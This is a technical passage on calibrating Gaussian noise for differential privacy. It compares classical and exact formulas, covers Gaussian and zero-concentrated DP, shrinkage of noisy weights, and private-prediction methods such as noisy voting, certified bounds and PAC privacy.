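For Δ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is 3.730. At this σ, the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability 1.62 × 10⁻⁴ under D, which is sixteen times δ. The same outputs have probability 5.58 × 10⁻⁵ under D′. Multiplying this by e gives 1.52 × 10⁻⁴, and subtracting the result from the probability under D leaves 10⁻⁵, which equals δ. The classical formula gives σ = 4.845. Requiring the privacy loss to exceed ε with probability at most δ, and computing that probability exactly, gives σ = 4.379. More than half of the reduction from 4.845 to 3.730 comes from subtracting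 the D′ term.

### Finding σ by computer

Because σ appears inside Φ, no formula gives it directly. The left side of the condition falls steadily as σ rises, so a program can find σ by bisection. It starts with one value that is too small and one that is large enough, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats.

Balle and Wang write σ = rΔ/√(2ε) and search for r. At r = 1 the expression Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ changes sign, which can make the calculation unstable, so they treat r above and below 1 separately. Practical values of δ nearly always need r above 1. With u = (r − 1/r)²/2 the condition becomes

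Φ(−√(εu)) − e^ε · Φ(−√(ε(u + 2))) ≤ δ.

The program doubles u until the condition holds, then bisects. It converts the resulting u back to r = √(1 + u/2) + √(u/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, u is about 12.93 and r is about 5.28, which gives σ = 3.73.

Rounding errors can spoil the search in two ways. Statistical software often computes Φ(t) as (1 + erf(t/√2))/2, where erf is the error function. For a very negative t, erf is so close to −1 that adding 1 destroys most of the digits. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic the resulting error in Φ can reach about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the condition multiplies it by e^ε. At ε = 30 this produces an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, thirty times a δ of 10⁻⁵. The complementary error function, erfc, stays accurate for small values and avoids the problem. Zhao and colleagues restate the condition in terms of it. They solve

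erfc(a) − e^ε · erfc(√(a² + ε)) = 2δ

for a, and then set σ = (a + √(a² + ε))·Δ/(ε√2).

At small ε the two terms in the condition nearly cancel. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ they are about 0.00111 and 0.00110, and at smaller ε they agree in more digits. Developers can round the final σ up slightly and recheck the condition in higher precision.

Software libraries now include the search. *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (2026) used the version in IBM's DiffPrivLib to protect features of brain-wave recordings, with Δ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At ε = 1 the exact σ is 14.9 on every coordinate, almost four times Δ, the largest possible distance between two people's feature vectors. In the study, the noise distorted the features substantially, because even exactly calibrated noise is large when the sensitivity is large.

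### How the two formulas compare

The table uses Δ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Its last column gives the actual δ for the classical σ at the stated ε.

| ε | Classical σ | Exact σ | δ achieved by the classical σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.45 | 30.75 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 4.845 | 3.730 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 0.4845 | 0.4999 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Exact calibration lowers σ by 37% at ε = 0.1 and by 23% at ε = 1 compared with the classical formula. In the running example (Δ = 0.004, ε = 1), σ falls from 0.0194 to 0.0149, which reduces the typical length of the noise vector from 0.54 to 0.42. With the classical formula, the developer would need about 65,000 images instead of 50,000 to reach the same noise level. Balle and Wang found that the noise variance falls by a factor of at least 1.4 even for ε near 1, and by more when δ is larger.

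#### Very small and very large ε

As ε approaches 0, the classical σ grows without limit, but the exact σ does not. The condition turns into

Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − Φ(−Δ/(2σ)) ≤ δ,

which for small δ gives σ ≈ Δ/(δ√(2π)), or about 0.4Δ/δ. This ceiling is very high for normal values of δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵ it is about 39,900Δ, and the classical formula exceeds it only for ε below 0.00012. The practical gain at small ε is the one in the table's first row.

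When ε is large, the exact σ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ε. Zhao and colleagues proved that it approaches Δ/√(2ε) as ε grows, though slowly, and at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it is still more than twice that value. Any reasonable δ needs a σ larger than Δ/√(2ε), because at that value the average privacy loss is exactly ε and the loss exceeds ε half the time. At ε = 10, the true δ would be 0.41. The classical σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, so it eventually becomes too small to guarantee (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For ε above 4 ln(1.25/δ), which is 47 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even the average privacy loss under the classical σ exceeds ε.

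### Published papers with too little noise

Zhao and colleagues calculated the largest ε for which the classical formula gives enough noise. The limit is 7.47 at δ = 10⁻³, 8.00 at 10⁻⁴, 8.43 at 10⁻⁵ and 8.79 at 10⁻⁶. The 2006 version of the formula adds slightly more noise and is valid up to ε = 9.39 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Between ε = 1 and these limits, the formula gives enough noise, although its proof does not cover that range. A larger constant would only raise the limit, because any σ of the form F(δ)·Δ/ε is too small once ε is large enough.

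Their literature review found twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that used one of the two classical formulas beyond its limit. The table shows five of these cases, scaled to Δ = 1. The last column gives the ε that the noise provided at the stated δ, computed from the exact condition.

| Stated ε | δ | σ used | σ required | Real ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3746 | 0.3813 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2248 | 0.2818 | 14.7 |
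| 10 | 0.01 | 0.3108 | 0.3501 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.3776 | 0.4061 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.4845 | 0.4999 | 10.4 |

Where δ was small, the stated ε was nearly right, but the error grows quickly with ε. One paper stated ε = 31.62 at δ = 10⁻⁴ but added only about 70% of the required noise, so its actual ε was about 53. Four of the twelve papers also used δ = 0.1, which weakens the guarantee more than the wrong formula does, because it would allow a procedure to publish each person's record with a probability of 10%.

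#### Closed-form substitutes

Zhao and colleagues also wanted a formula that a developer could evaluate without a search. For any ε and any δ below 0.5, they proved that it is enough to set

σ = (c + √(c² + ε))·Δ/(ε√2), with c² = ln(2/(√(16δ + 1) − 1)).

For small δ, c² is close to ln(1/(4δ)). The formula gives the correct scaling for both small and large ε, with noise falling as 1/ε when ε is small and as 1/√ε when ε is large.

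The substitute formula is always safe but gives up much of the noise reduction from exact calibration. At δ = 10⁻⁵ and Δ = 1, it gives a noise level of 45.1 for ε = 0.1, 4.61 for ε = 1 and 0.542 for ε = 10. The value at ε = 1 is only 5% below the classical one and 24% above the exact one. A second version, which uses the inverse of the complementary error function, comes closer to the exact value. Zhao and colleagues suggest these formulas for devices with little computing power and as starting points for the search. For a trained model, the search takes very little computation compared with training, so a developer has little reason to use the substitute instead of the exact value.

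### The formula in papers of 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still state the classical formula without its condition on ε. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives it "for any" ε above 0. The definition in Ghitu and Wicker (2026) limits δ but not ε. Neither omission affects the main results, because Rinberg and colleagues compute their guarantees with a numerical accountant, and the method that Ghitu and Wicker propose for releasing weights adds Cauchy or Laplace noise.

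Omitting the limit on ε can matter more when the formula sets the noise for a baseline. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) study how to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. One of their baselines scales the finished weights down to length C₀ and adds noise of variance 8C₀² ln(1.25/δ)/ε², which is the classical formula with Δ = 2C₀. They state no limit on ε for this baseline, although one of their theorems uses the exact expression and restricts a simpler version to ε below 1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the baseline has 30% more noise than it needs when ε = 1, so it looks worse than it should. Above ε = 8.43, it has too little noise and looks better than it should.

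Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also leave out the condition, and say that the classical construction can add substantial excess noise at moderate and low levels of privacy. It does add more noise than necessary up to about ε = 8, but beyond that it adds too little. Their examples of real budgets include ε = 14.4 for LinkedIn's labour market statistics and 19.61 for the 2020 US census redistricting data. A developer who applied the classical formula at ε = 19.61 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would add noise with standard deviation 0.247Δ where 0.294Δ is necessary, and the real ε would be about 24.8. In their experiments, Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann compare against exact calibration.

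Other papers do state the limit. *Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026) and *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) both require ε between 0 and 1, and the second also refers readers to Balle and Wang's version. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025) give the formula only for that range in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*.

Exact calibration has not replaced the formulas everywhere. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) rejects it because it gives no explicit expression for σ, and derives a new bound instead. An explicit expression helps when σ is used in further algebra, but not when a developer only needs a number. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (2026) is an example of the latter. It adds exactly calibrated noise once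 to an average of the data, with δ = 1/n², and post-processes the noisy average to get parameter estimates and synthetic data.

### Gaussian differential privacy

The exact condition depends on Δ and σ only through their ratio, μ = Δ/σ, which *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses as its measure of privacy.

They start from an attacker who sees the output and must decide whether it came from D or D′. Along the line that joins the two noiseless outputs, and in units of σ, the attacker sees one draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of either 0 or μ. The best strategy is to answer "D′" when the draw exceeds some threshold. If the attacker accepts a false alarm rate α, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and the rate of missed detections is

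G(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling any two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1). The Gaussian mechanism satisfies this with exactly μ = Δ/σ, where Δ is the sensitivity and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Dong and colleagues consider μ up to 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private, because at μ = 3 an attacker can keep both the false positive and false negative rates at 7%. At μ = 6 both can be as low as 0.1%.

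An attacker who starts from even odds guesses correctly with probability at most Φ(μ/2). For exactly calibrated noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, the table compares this bound with the one that ε alone implies.

| ε | μ | Best accuracy at even odds | Limit from ε alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 50.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.268 | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 84.1% | 99.995% |

A single pair (ε, δ) mainly describes the rare outputs with a large privacy loss, so Gaussian noise protects typical outputs much better than its ε suggests.

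The reported ε also depends heavily on the choice of δ. For the same noise, with σ = √2 and Δ = 1, *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) gives ε = 3.31 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 5.43 at δ = 10⁻¹⁴. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the (ε, δ) pair would allow an attacker with a 1% false alarm rate to detect a person's record 89% of the time, but the formula for G, with μ = 0.707, gives a true maximum of 5.3%.

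#### Converting and combining

Dong and colleagues show that μ-Gaussian differential privacy is equivalent to satisfying (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every ε ≥ 0 with

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

This is Balle and Wang's condition with μ in place of Δ/σ. A developer can thus report μ, and readers can compute ε for any δ. For example, μ = 1 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Several Gaussian releases from the same data have a combined μ of √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), a rule that *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) also gives. The derivation of the classical formula uses the same rule for ratios of sensitivity to noise, and here the rule is exact. For 100 releases with Δ = 1 and an overall target of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the developer finds the overall μ of 0.268 and gives each release a tenth of it. Each release then needs noise of σ = 37.3, compared with 48.45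 from the classical formula.

A group of k records can move the output by at most kΔ, so μ becomes kμ for the group. For the user with 20 training examples, the standard conversion weakened ε = 2 to ε = 40. If the release was Gaussian, μ rises from 0.202 to 4.04, which gives ε ≈ 25 at the same δ.

For DP-SGD with random batches, the one-number view is only an approximation. Each record takes part in only some steps, so the privacy loss of a step is not normally distributed. Dong and colleagues proved that the combined loss of many steps approaches the Gaussian form, just as a sum of many random numbers approaches a normal distribution. For a finite number of steps, the approximation can understate ε, which Rinberg and colleagues count as a known defect, so developers still need an accountant for DP-SGD.

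#### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

Many systems track privacy with a different single number, ρ, from a definition Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke published in 2016. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy if the Rényi divergence of order s between its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most ρs for every s above 1. For the Gaussian mechanism, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) = μ²/2. The ρ of several releases together is the sum of their individual ρ values.

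Rinberg and colleagues state the usual conversion from Rényi divergence, which in this case gives

ε = ρs + ln(1/δ)/(s − 1)

for any order s. The smallest value occurs at s = 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ), and then

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Solving for the noise gives σ = (√L + √(L + ε))·Δ/(ε√2), with L = ln(1/δ). This is the closed formula from Zhao and colleagues with L in place of the slightly smaller c², so it is valid for every ε but always adds more noise than theirs. For Δ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives σ = 4.90 at ε = 1, more than even the classical formula, and σ = 0.568 at ε = 10.

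The loss occurs only in the conversion. Noise with σ = 3.730 has ρ = 0.036, which the conversion turns into ε = 1.32 at δ = 10⁻⁵ instead of the exact value of 1. If every release used the Gaussian mechanism, the developer can add up the ρ values, set μ = √(2ρ) and apply the exact formula. This shortcut is not valid for other mechanisms, because a limit on ρ alone does not imply Gaussian differential privacy.

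### Shrinking the noisy weights

Exact calibration gives the least Gaussian noise that meets a given (ε, δ) target, but the developer can still reduce the error after adding the noise. The noise level σ depends only on the sensitivity Δ, ε and δ, so it can be public. Any correction that uses only σ and the noisy vector is therefore post-processing and keeps the same privacy guarantee.

Let y be the noisy vector, θ the true one and d the number of coordinates. Noise makes vectors longer, because the squared length of y is on average ‖θ‖² + dσ². Moving y towards zero corrects for this. If the coordinates of θ were themselves normal draws with mean 0 and variance w², the best factor would be w²/(w² + σ²), which equals 1 − σ²/(w² + σ²). The developer does not know w, but can estimate w² + σ² from the length of y. This gives the James–Stein estimator, which statisticians have used since the middle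 of the twentieth century:

θ̂ = (1 − (d − 2)σ²/‖y‖²)·y.

For d of at least 3, its expected squared error is below dσ², the error of y, whatever θ is. With normally distributed coordinates the error is

dσ²·(1 − ((d − 2)/d)·σ²/(w² + σ²)).

Balle and Wang give the factor as (d − 2)²/d², which slightly understates the gain. When the noise is as large as the weights (w = σ) and d is large, shrinkage halves the squared error.

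In the running example, the exact noise vector has a length of about 0.42. Shrinkage reduces the distance between the released and true weights by about 8% if the true weight vector has length 1, and by about 42% if it has length 0.3. Shrinkage also makes a linear classifier's predicted probabilities less extreme, but it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which class the classifier chooses.

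Balle and Wang also tested soft-thresholding, which moves each coordinate towards zero by σ√(2 ln d) and sets any coordinate with a smaller absolute value to zero. Soft-thresholding changes the direction of the vector, so it can change the class that a model predicts. With d = 784 the threshold is 3.65σ, and the method helps only if most of the model's true weights are close to zero.

They ran their experiments on statistics instead of trained weights. For means of 500 vectors at ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁴, both corrections reduced the error, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and James–Stein did better in high dimensions. Soft-thresholding did better for histograms with mostly empty bins. But at ε = 1, Laplace noise gave lower error on the histograms than exactly calibrated Gaussian noise, even with either correction.

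The largest test used counts of taxi pick-ups and drop-offs at 3,784 Manhattan road junctions within one hour. To protect each cab, Balle and Wang assumed that no driver makes more than five trips an hour and set Δ = 5, with δ = 10⁻⁶. The corrections reduced the squared error by orders of magnitude at very small ε and by a small factor at moderate ε. Above ε = 5, soft-thresholding gave slightly less accurate maps than the uncorrected noisy counts.

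## Private predictions from noisy weights, 2018–2026

Most people use a model for its predictions and never look at its weights. Predictions computed from noisy weights are post-processing, so any number of them together have the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the weights. A developer can also keep an ordinary model hidden on a server and add noise to each answer, which researchers call private prediction. The privacy loss then grows with the number of queries.

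### One draw of noise for all queries

The classifier in the running example computes a score θ·x for an image x and picks the class from the sign of the score. The developer releases θ + Z, where the noise Z has standard deviation σ = 0.0149 on each of the 784 coordinates, for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Anyone who uses these weights gets the score

θ·x + Z·x.

The error Z·x is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖x‖. Images have length at most 1, so the standard deviation is at most 0.0149, even though the whole noise vector is about 0.42 long. Only the part of the noise that points along x affects the score, and in 784 dimensions that part is small unless someone chooses x to match the noise. An error of this size changes the predicted class only when the score is close to zero.

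The developer draws Z once, so the same image gets the same score every time, and similar images get similar errors.

The developer could instead hide θ and add fresh noise to each score. Replacing one training record moves θ, and therefore the score of any image, by at most 0.004. A single answer then needs noise with standard deviation 0.0149, the same as the error from noisy weights. For B answers, the rule for repeated Gaussian releases multiplies the noise by √B. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in each score at ε = 1. The columns for δ = 0 use Chaudhuri and colleagues' noise for the weights and Laplace noise for the answers.

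| Number of answers | Noisy weights, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Noisy answers, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Noisy weights, δ = 0 | Noisy answers, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0149 | 0.0149 | 0.112 | 0.0057 |
| 100 | 0.0149 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.0149 | 1.49 | 0.112 | 57 |

An image with a score of exactly 0 has a predicted probability of 50%. A one-standard-deviation error from the noisy weights moves that probability to 49.6% or 50.4%. If the service plans for 10,000 answers, a one-standard-deviation error moves it to 18% or 82%.

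The service needs so much noise because an attacker can ask about the same image 10,000 times and average the answers, which brings the error back down to 0.0149.

In this example, with Gaussian noise, the hidden model never gives a more accurate score than the noisy weights. With δ = 0, it is more accurate for up to about 20 answers, because in that case the noise on the weights grows with √d and the noise on a single answer does not.

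A service that adds noise to its answers has to limit the length of the inputs it accepts, because an input ten times as long lets one record change the score by ten times as much. It also has to fix the number of answers in advance and stop when it reaches that number. If the noise is added to the weights instead, a long input makes the score less accurate but doesn't affect privacy.

### What the guarantee does not cover

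The guarantee protects the records in the training set. Van der Maaten and Hannun's definition compares two datasets that differ in one training example, with the same queries for both. A patient who sends a scan to a hospital's server still shows the scan to the hospital, and anyone who sees the prediction may learn her diagnosis. If the weights are released, she can run the model on her own computer and send nothing.

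The noise does not protect later training data either. If a clinic downloads the noisy weights and fine-tunes them on records from 500 of its own patients, the original records keep their guarantee because the clinic never uses them, but the 500 patients have none unless the clinic adds its own noise. If the developer fine-tunes on the original records and publishes the new weights, that is another release. Two releases with ε = 1 each, both with exactly calibrated Gaussian noise, together satisfy ε ≈ 1.46 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A decision threshold that the developer tunes on the private records is also a separate release.

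Nor does the noise hide general facts about the population, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

### Private prediction in theory

Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, formally defined private prediction. A prediction interface holds a dataset and answers queries, and its answers may depend on earlier queries. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the whole record of questions and answers satisfies the usual inequality for neighbouring datasets, whatever strategy the questioner uses. They pointed out that hiding a model does not by itself protect its training data, since other researchers had already detected training records using only the answers of Google's and Amazon's prediction services.

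Researchers studied private prediction because releasing weights privately can require far more data than answering queries privately. They mostly studied how much data a single answer needs and relied on composition rules for longer sequences of answers.

Dwork and Feldman's method splits the data into r disjoint parts, trains an ordinary model on each, and releases a noisy majority vote. One record can change only one of the r votes. If a perfect rule exists and the developer wants an error rate of α, a number of parts proportional to ln(1/α)/ε is enough. The method works with any learning algorithm, and Dwork and Feldman proved that in the worst case no method for giving a single private answer can succeed with much less data.

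The gap between releasing a model and releasing a single prediction is widest when learning a cut-off on a line, where points at or above an unknown value a have label 1 and all others have label 0. If a can be any whole number from 1 to N, the number of examples needed to release a cut-off with δ = 0 grows with log N, so no finite number is enough when a can be any real number. To predict a single label, 12 ln(2/α)/(αε) examples suffice, whatever N is. With α = ε = 0.1, that is about 3,600 examples, and the expected error is at most 11% if a perfect cut-off exists.

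Their algorithm for this problem sorts the examples and, to answer a query x, goes through those below x in increasing order. It starts with a probability of one half. Each example with label 1 raises the probability by a factor of about e^ε and each example with label 0 lowers it by the same factor, but the algorithm keeps the probability between α and 1 − α. It answers 1 with the final probability. Changing one example alters one step, and the later steps don't magnify the change.

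Dwork and Feldman showed that, for convex models, one private answer needs about 1/(εα²) examples to come within α of the best loss. Earlier methods for releasing private weights needed about √d times as many. This advantage holds for convex losses in general but not for the linear classifier in the running example, where the score from noisy weights has an error of 0.0149 for any d, the same as a single noisy answer. Bassily and colleagues proved a lower bound of √d/(εn), but it applies to weights confined to a fixed region, and weights with Gaussian noise usually lie outside it.

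### The 2020 comparison

Van der Maaten and Hannun made the first experimental comparison of the two approaches. Three of their five methods (output perturbation, objective perturbation and DP-SGD) protect the weights. The other two protect the predictions. One adds noise to the class scores of a hidden model, and the other, subsample-and-aggregate, is the noisy vote that Dwork and Feldman described.

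For the vote, they trained T = 256 models on separate parts of the data. The service returns each class with probability proportional to e^(βc), where c is the number of models that voted for it and β sets how strongly votes count. For B answers at δ = 0, β = ε/B, so with ε = 1 and 100 answers, β is 0.01. Even if all 256 models agree on a label, it has weight e^2.56 ≈ 12.9 and the other nine digits have weight 1 each, so the service returns that label only 59% of the time.

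They trained linear models on MNIST with ten classes and repeated every experiment 100 times with fresh noise. Most tests allowed 100 answers.

#### Results on MNIST

With δ = 0 and 100 answers, the vote was the most accurate method for most values of ε, but objective perturbation was the most accurate when ε was small. At ε = 1, objective perturbation became more accurate than the vote once the service had to give about 80 answers.

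The real crossover probably comes sooner, because setting β = ε/B gives less privacy than stated. Changing one record can move a vote from one class to another. The lost vote shrinks the total weight and the added vote raises the new class's weight, so the log of that class's probability can change by up to 2β. For 256 models that all agree, ten classes and 80 answers at β = 1/80, the real ε is about 1.7. The same β supports only about 47 answers at ε = 1.

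With δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD and objective perturbation became at least as accurate as the vote for every number of answers, and DP-SGD was the best method overall. Output and objective perturbation improved greatly because they could use the shorter Gaussian noise vectors.

A positive δ also improves the vote, because β can then fall as 1/√B instead of 1/B. At 100 answers, β doubles to 0.02, and the vote returns a unanimous label 95% of the time. At 10,000 answers, it returns a unanimous label only 16% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

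Adding noise to the scores performed poorly everywhere. With ten classes, λ = 0.01, 50,000 records and δ = 0, the noise for 100 answers has a standard deviation of about 1.9 on each score, compared with 0.5 from noisy weights. With δ above 0, van der Maaten and Hannun combined the privacy losses of the answers using a general composition theorem instead of the exact rule for Gaussian noise. At 100 answers, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that theorem requires about five times as much noise as the exact rule. The method would have done better with the exact rule, but it still could not beat noisy weights for a linear model.

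They also varied the size of the training set, using up to a million generated digits. The vote did best with little data, partly because averaging many models smooths out their errors. Its accuracy rose less with more data because the number of models stayed at 256. Output and objective perturbation, whose noise shrinks as the data grow, did well on the large sets.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

The photograph experiments used a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network that reaches 86.6% accuracy without privacy. The sensitivity bounds for convex models do not apply to it, so the only options were DP-SGD and the vote. The vote used 16 models, each trained on about 3,100 images.

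At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD was more accurate than voting once the service had to give about five answers. With only 16 votes, even when all of them agree, the service returns their label about 73% of the time at five answers and 35% at ten. Voting was more accurate only when ε was large and the number of answers was small. Neither method did well. Even at ε = 5, the best private model was at least 30% less accurate than the non-private one.

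Private prediction still has uses that private training does not cover. The noisy vote treats the models as black boxes, so it works for models that DP-SGD cannot train, such as decision trees. Van der Maaten and Hannun thought that better privacy accounting might close part of the gap, because the composition rules assign the same privacy loss to an easy query that all models agree on as to a difficult one.

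### Hiding a model that already has noisy weights

A developer can add noise to the weights and then release only the model's predictions. Because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, these predictions leak no more than the noisy weights would. Whether they leak less depends on who chooses the inputs.

Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, studied this for linear regression with output perturbation. In the running example, the attacker knows two neighbouring datasets and the weights each would give, and wants to tell which dataset the developer used. Let v be the difference between the two weight vectors. The attacker sends one query x, the unit vector along v. The answer is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its mean differs by ‖v‖ between the two cases. The ratio ‖v‖/σ also determines the privacy loss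 from releasing all 784 weights, because the other 783 directions contain only noise.

Pierquin and colleagues proved that, for every query, some pair of neighbouring datasets leaks as much through the answer as through the full weights. Real datasets may leak less than this worst case, because in a model with several outputs a record can change the weights in several directions, and a single query captures only the largest of these changes. If the model is trained to convergence with noisy gradient descent and the neighbouring datasets differ in one label, an attacker can always find a query whose answer leaks as much as the full weights.

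Ordinary users do not aim their queries this way. If 100 users send the classifier images in unrelated random directions, the answers together capture on average 100/784 of the squared length of v, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.33 instead of 1. A developer cannot guarantee this lower ε, because the next user may be an attacker. Anyone with the answers to 784 linearly independent queries can solve for the noisy weights exactly.

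The leak can be smaller if nobody outside sees the inputs. Pierquin and colleagues considered a developer who feeds random normal inputs to the hidden model and publishes only the outputs as synthetic data. With one output and many weights, the output is approximately normal with mean zero under either dataset, so a changed record affects only its variance, and only slightly. In this approximation, the Rényi divergence, the measure of privacy loss that many accountants use, is about 1/(2d) of its value for the weights, or about 1/1,568 when d = 784. For m published outputs from a single-output model, the factor grows to about m/(2d), as long as m is far below d.

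These figures describe the normal approximation, and the proof for the real outputs contains a constant of unknown size. Numerical estimates suggested that the divergence falls roughly in proportion to 1/d for one output and 1/√d for ten. Pierquin and colleagues expect the result to have little practical impact for now. It does not help an ordinary prediction service, because users know their own inputs. A developer who hides noisy weights should therefore still report the ε of the weights.

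### Certified bounds on how far one record can change an answer

The noise added to a prediction has to be large enough for the worst possible dataset. For many queries, however, no small change to the real dataset would alter the predicted label. In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) tried to prove this for individual queries and added less noise where they succeeded.

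They start with a classifier that returns 0 or 1. One record can change the answer by at most 1, so the basic method adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε and returns 1 if the result is above 0.5. The noise changes the classifier's answer 30% of the time at ε = 1 and 48% of the time at ε = 0.1.

They computed limits on the value each weight could take if up to k records were added or removed, the same kind of limits that Ghitu and Wicker later used to release weights. Passing a query through the network with these limits in place of the weights gives limits on the answer. If every answer within those limits has the same label, adding or removing up to k records cannot change the label.

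Even a stable answer needs some noise, because its stability depends on the private data, and smooth sensitivity again sets the amount. If the label is stable for up to k changed records, the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βk), and with β = ε/6 it is enough to add noise from a Cauchy distribution with scale

6e^(−βk)/ε.

The result satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. Since the answer is a single number, β does not depend on the number of parameters, the factor that limited Ghitu and Wicker to compact models.

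At ε = 1 and k = 50, the Cauchy scale is 0.0014, and the service returns the wrong label for about 0.09% of queries instead of 30%. The gain vanishes at small ε because the Cauchy scale is below the Laplace scale only if k is above about 10.8/ε, or 11 records at ε = 1 and 108 at ε = 0.1.

The 2024 paper uses the discount e^(−2βk), which gives less noise than the theorem on smooth sensitivity appears to allow. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the discount as e^(−βk) but reproduces the results of the 2024 experiments. With e^(−βk), an answer has to be stable for twice as many changed records to get the same noise, so the published gains at small ε may be too large.

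#### Experiments

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on retinal scans. They trained a small convolutional network to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving one type of abnormality out of the training data, then fine-tuned its last layers on 7,754 private scans of that type. Accuracy on that type ended between 60% and 86%, depending on the settings. Stricter gradient clipping made more answers provably stable but lowered accuracy. For small k, well over 90% of the test scans had a stable label. The service kept its accuracy at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the basic method allowed.

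They also trained a network with one layer of 100 units to judge film reviews, using summaries of each review from the public language model GPT-2. Its accuracy was close to 80%, and some answers were stable for up to 50 changed records. The share of stable answers fell as training went on, so stopping early improved privacy. Training took 55 seconds with the limits and 25 seconds without them.

Sosnin and colleagues computed tighter limits by writing the whole training process as one large optimisation problem. On a two-dimensional toy dataset of 3,000 points, these limits lowered the noise further, and the smooth sensitivity was several orders of magnitude below 1 far from the boundary between the classes. Solving this problem exactly takes too much computation for large models. Interval limits take less computation, but they often need large batches or few passes through the data, and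 they are loose for problems with more than two classes.

Each answer still has its own ε, and these values combine, so giving 100 answers within an overall ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limits each answer to an ε of about 0.02. The Cauchy noise then beats the Laplace noise only for answers stable under more than 500 changed records, ten times the largest number in the film-review test. Certified bounds make a small number of answers much better, but noisy weights are still better for a service with many users.

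### PAC privacy

In 2023, Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed another kind of guarantee, PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy. It assumes that the training set is a random draw from a distribution the attacker knows, and it limits the attacker's chance of correctly guessing something about that draw. The amount of noise depends on how much the output varies between draws. A developer can measure this by running the training many times, so they don't have to prove a sensitivity bound.

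Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, applied this to classifiers.

1. Take a pool of records and form 128 subsets, so that each record is in exactly 64 of them.
2. Train one model on each subset and choose one of the 128 at random as the real model. The choice is the secret.
3. For each query, compute the answers of all 128 models. Add Gaussian noise to the real model's answer, scaled to how much the models disagree, and return the class that comes out highest.

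If all 128 models agree, the answer reveals nothing about which one is real, and the service adds no noise.

The privacy budget limits the mutual information between the secret and the answers, which measures how much the answers reduce an attacker's uncertainty about the secret. An attacker guessing whether a record was in the real training set starts with even odds. If the total mutual information is a small number I, the attacker is right with probability at most about ½ + √(I/2).

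Earlier attempts to add up the budget failed because an attacker can choose each query based on earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues had the service track what an ideal attacker would believe about the 128 models after each answer and use those beliefs to set the next noise level. They proved that the total is then at most the sum of the per-query budgets. With a budget of 2⁻³² per query, a million answers give a total of I ≈ 0.00023, and the attacker is right at most 51.08% of the time.

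#### Accuracy

The table shows test accuracy in percent. The middle column is the real model without noise, which trains on only half of the pool.

| Dataset | Ordinary training on the pool | Real model, no noise | PAC-private answers, 2⁻³² per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.39 | 87.17 | 85.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.37 | 95.80 | 87.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.02 | 77.79 | 56.11 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87.10 | 85.13 | 69.10 |
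| AG News | 91.61 | 90.44 | 79.25 |

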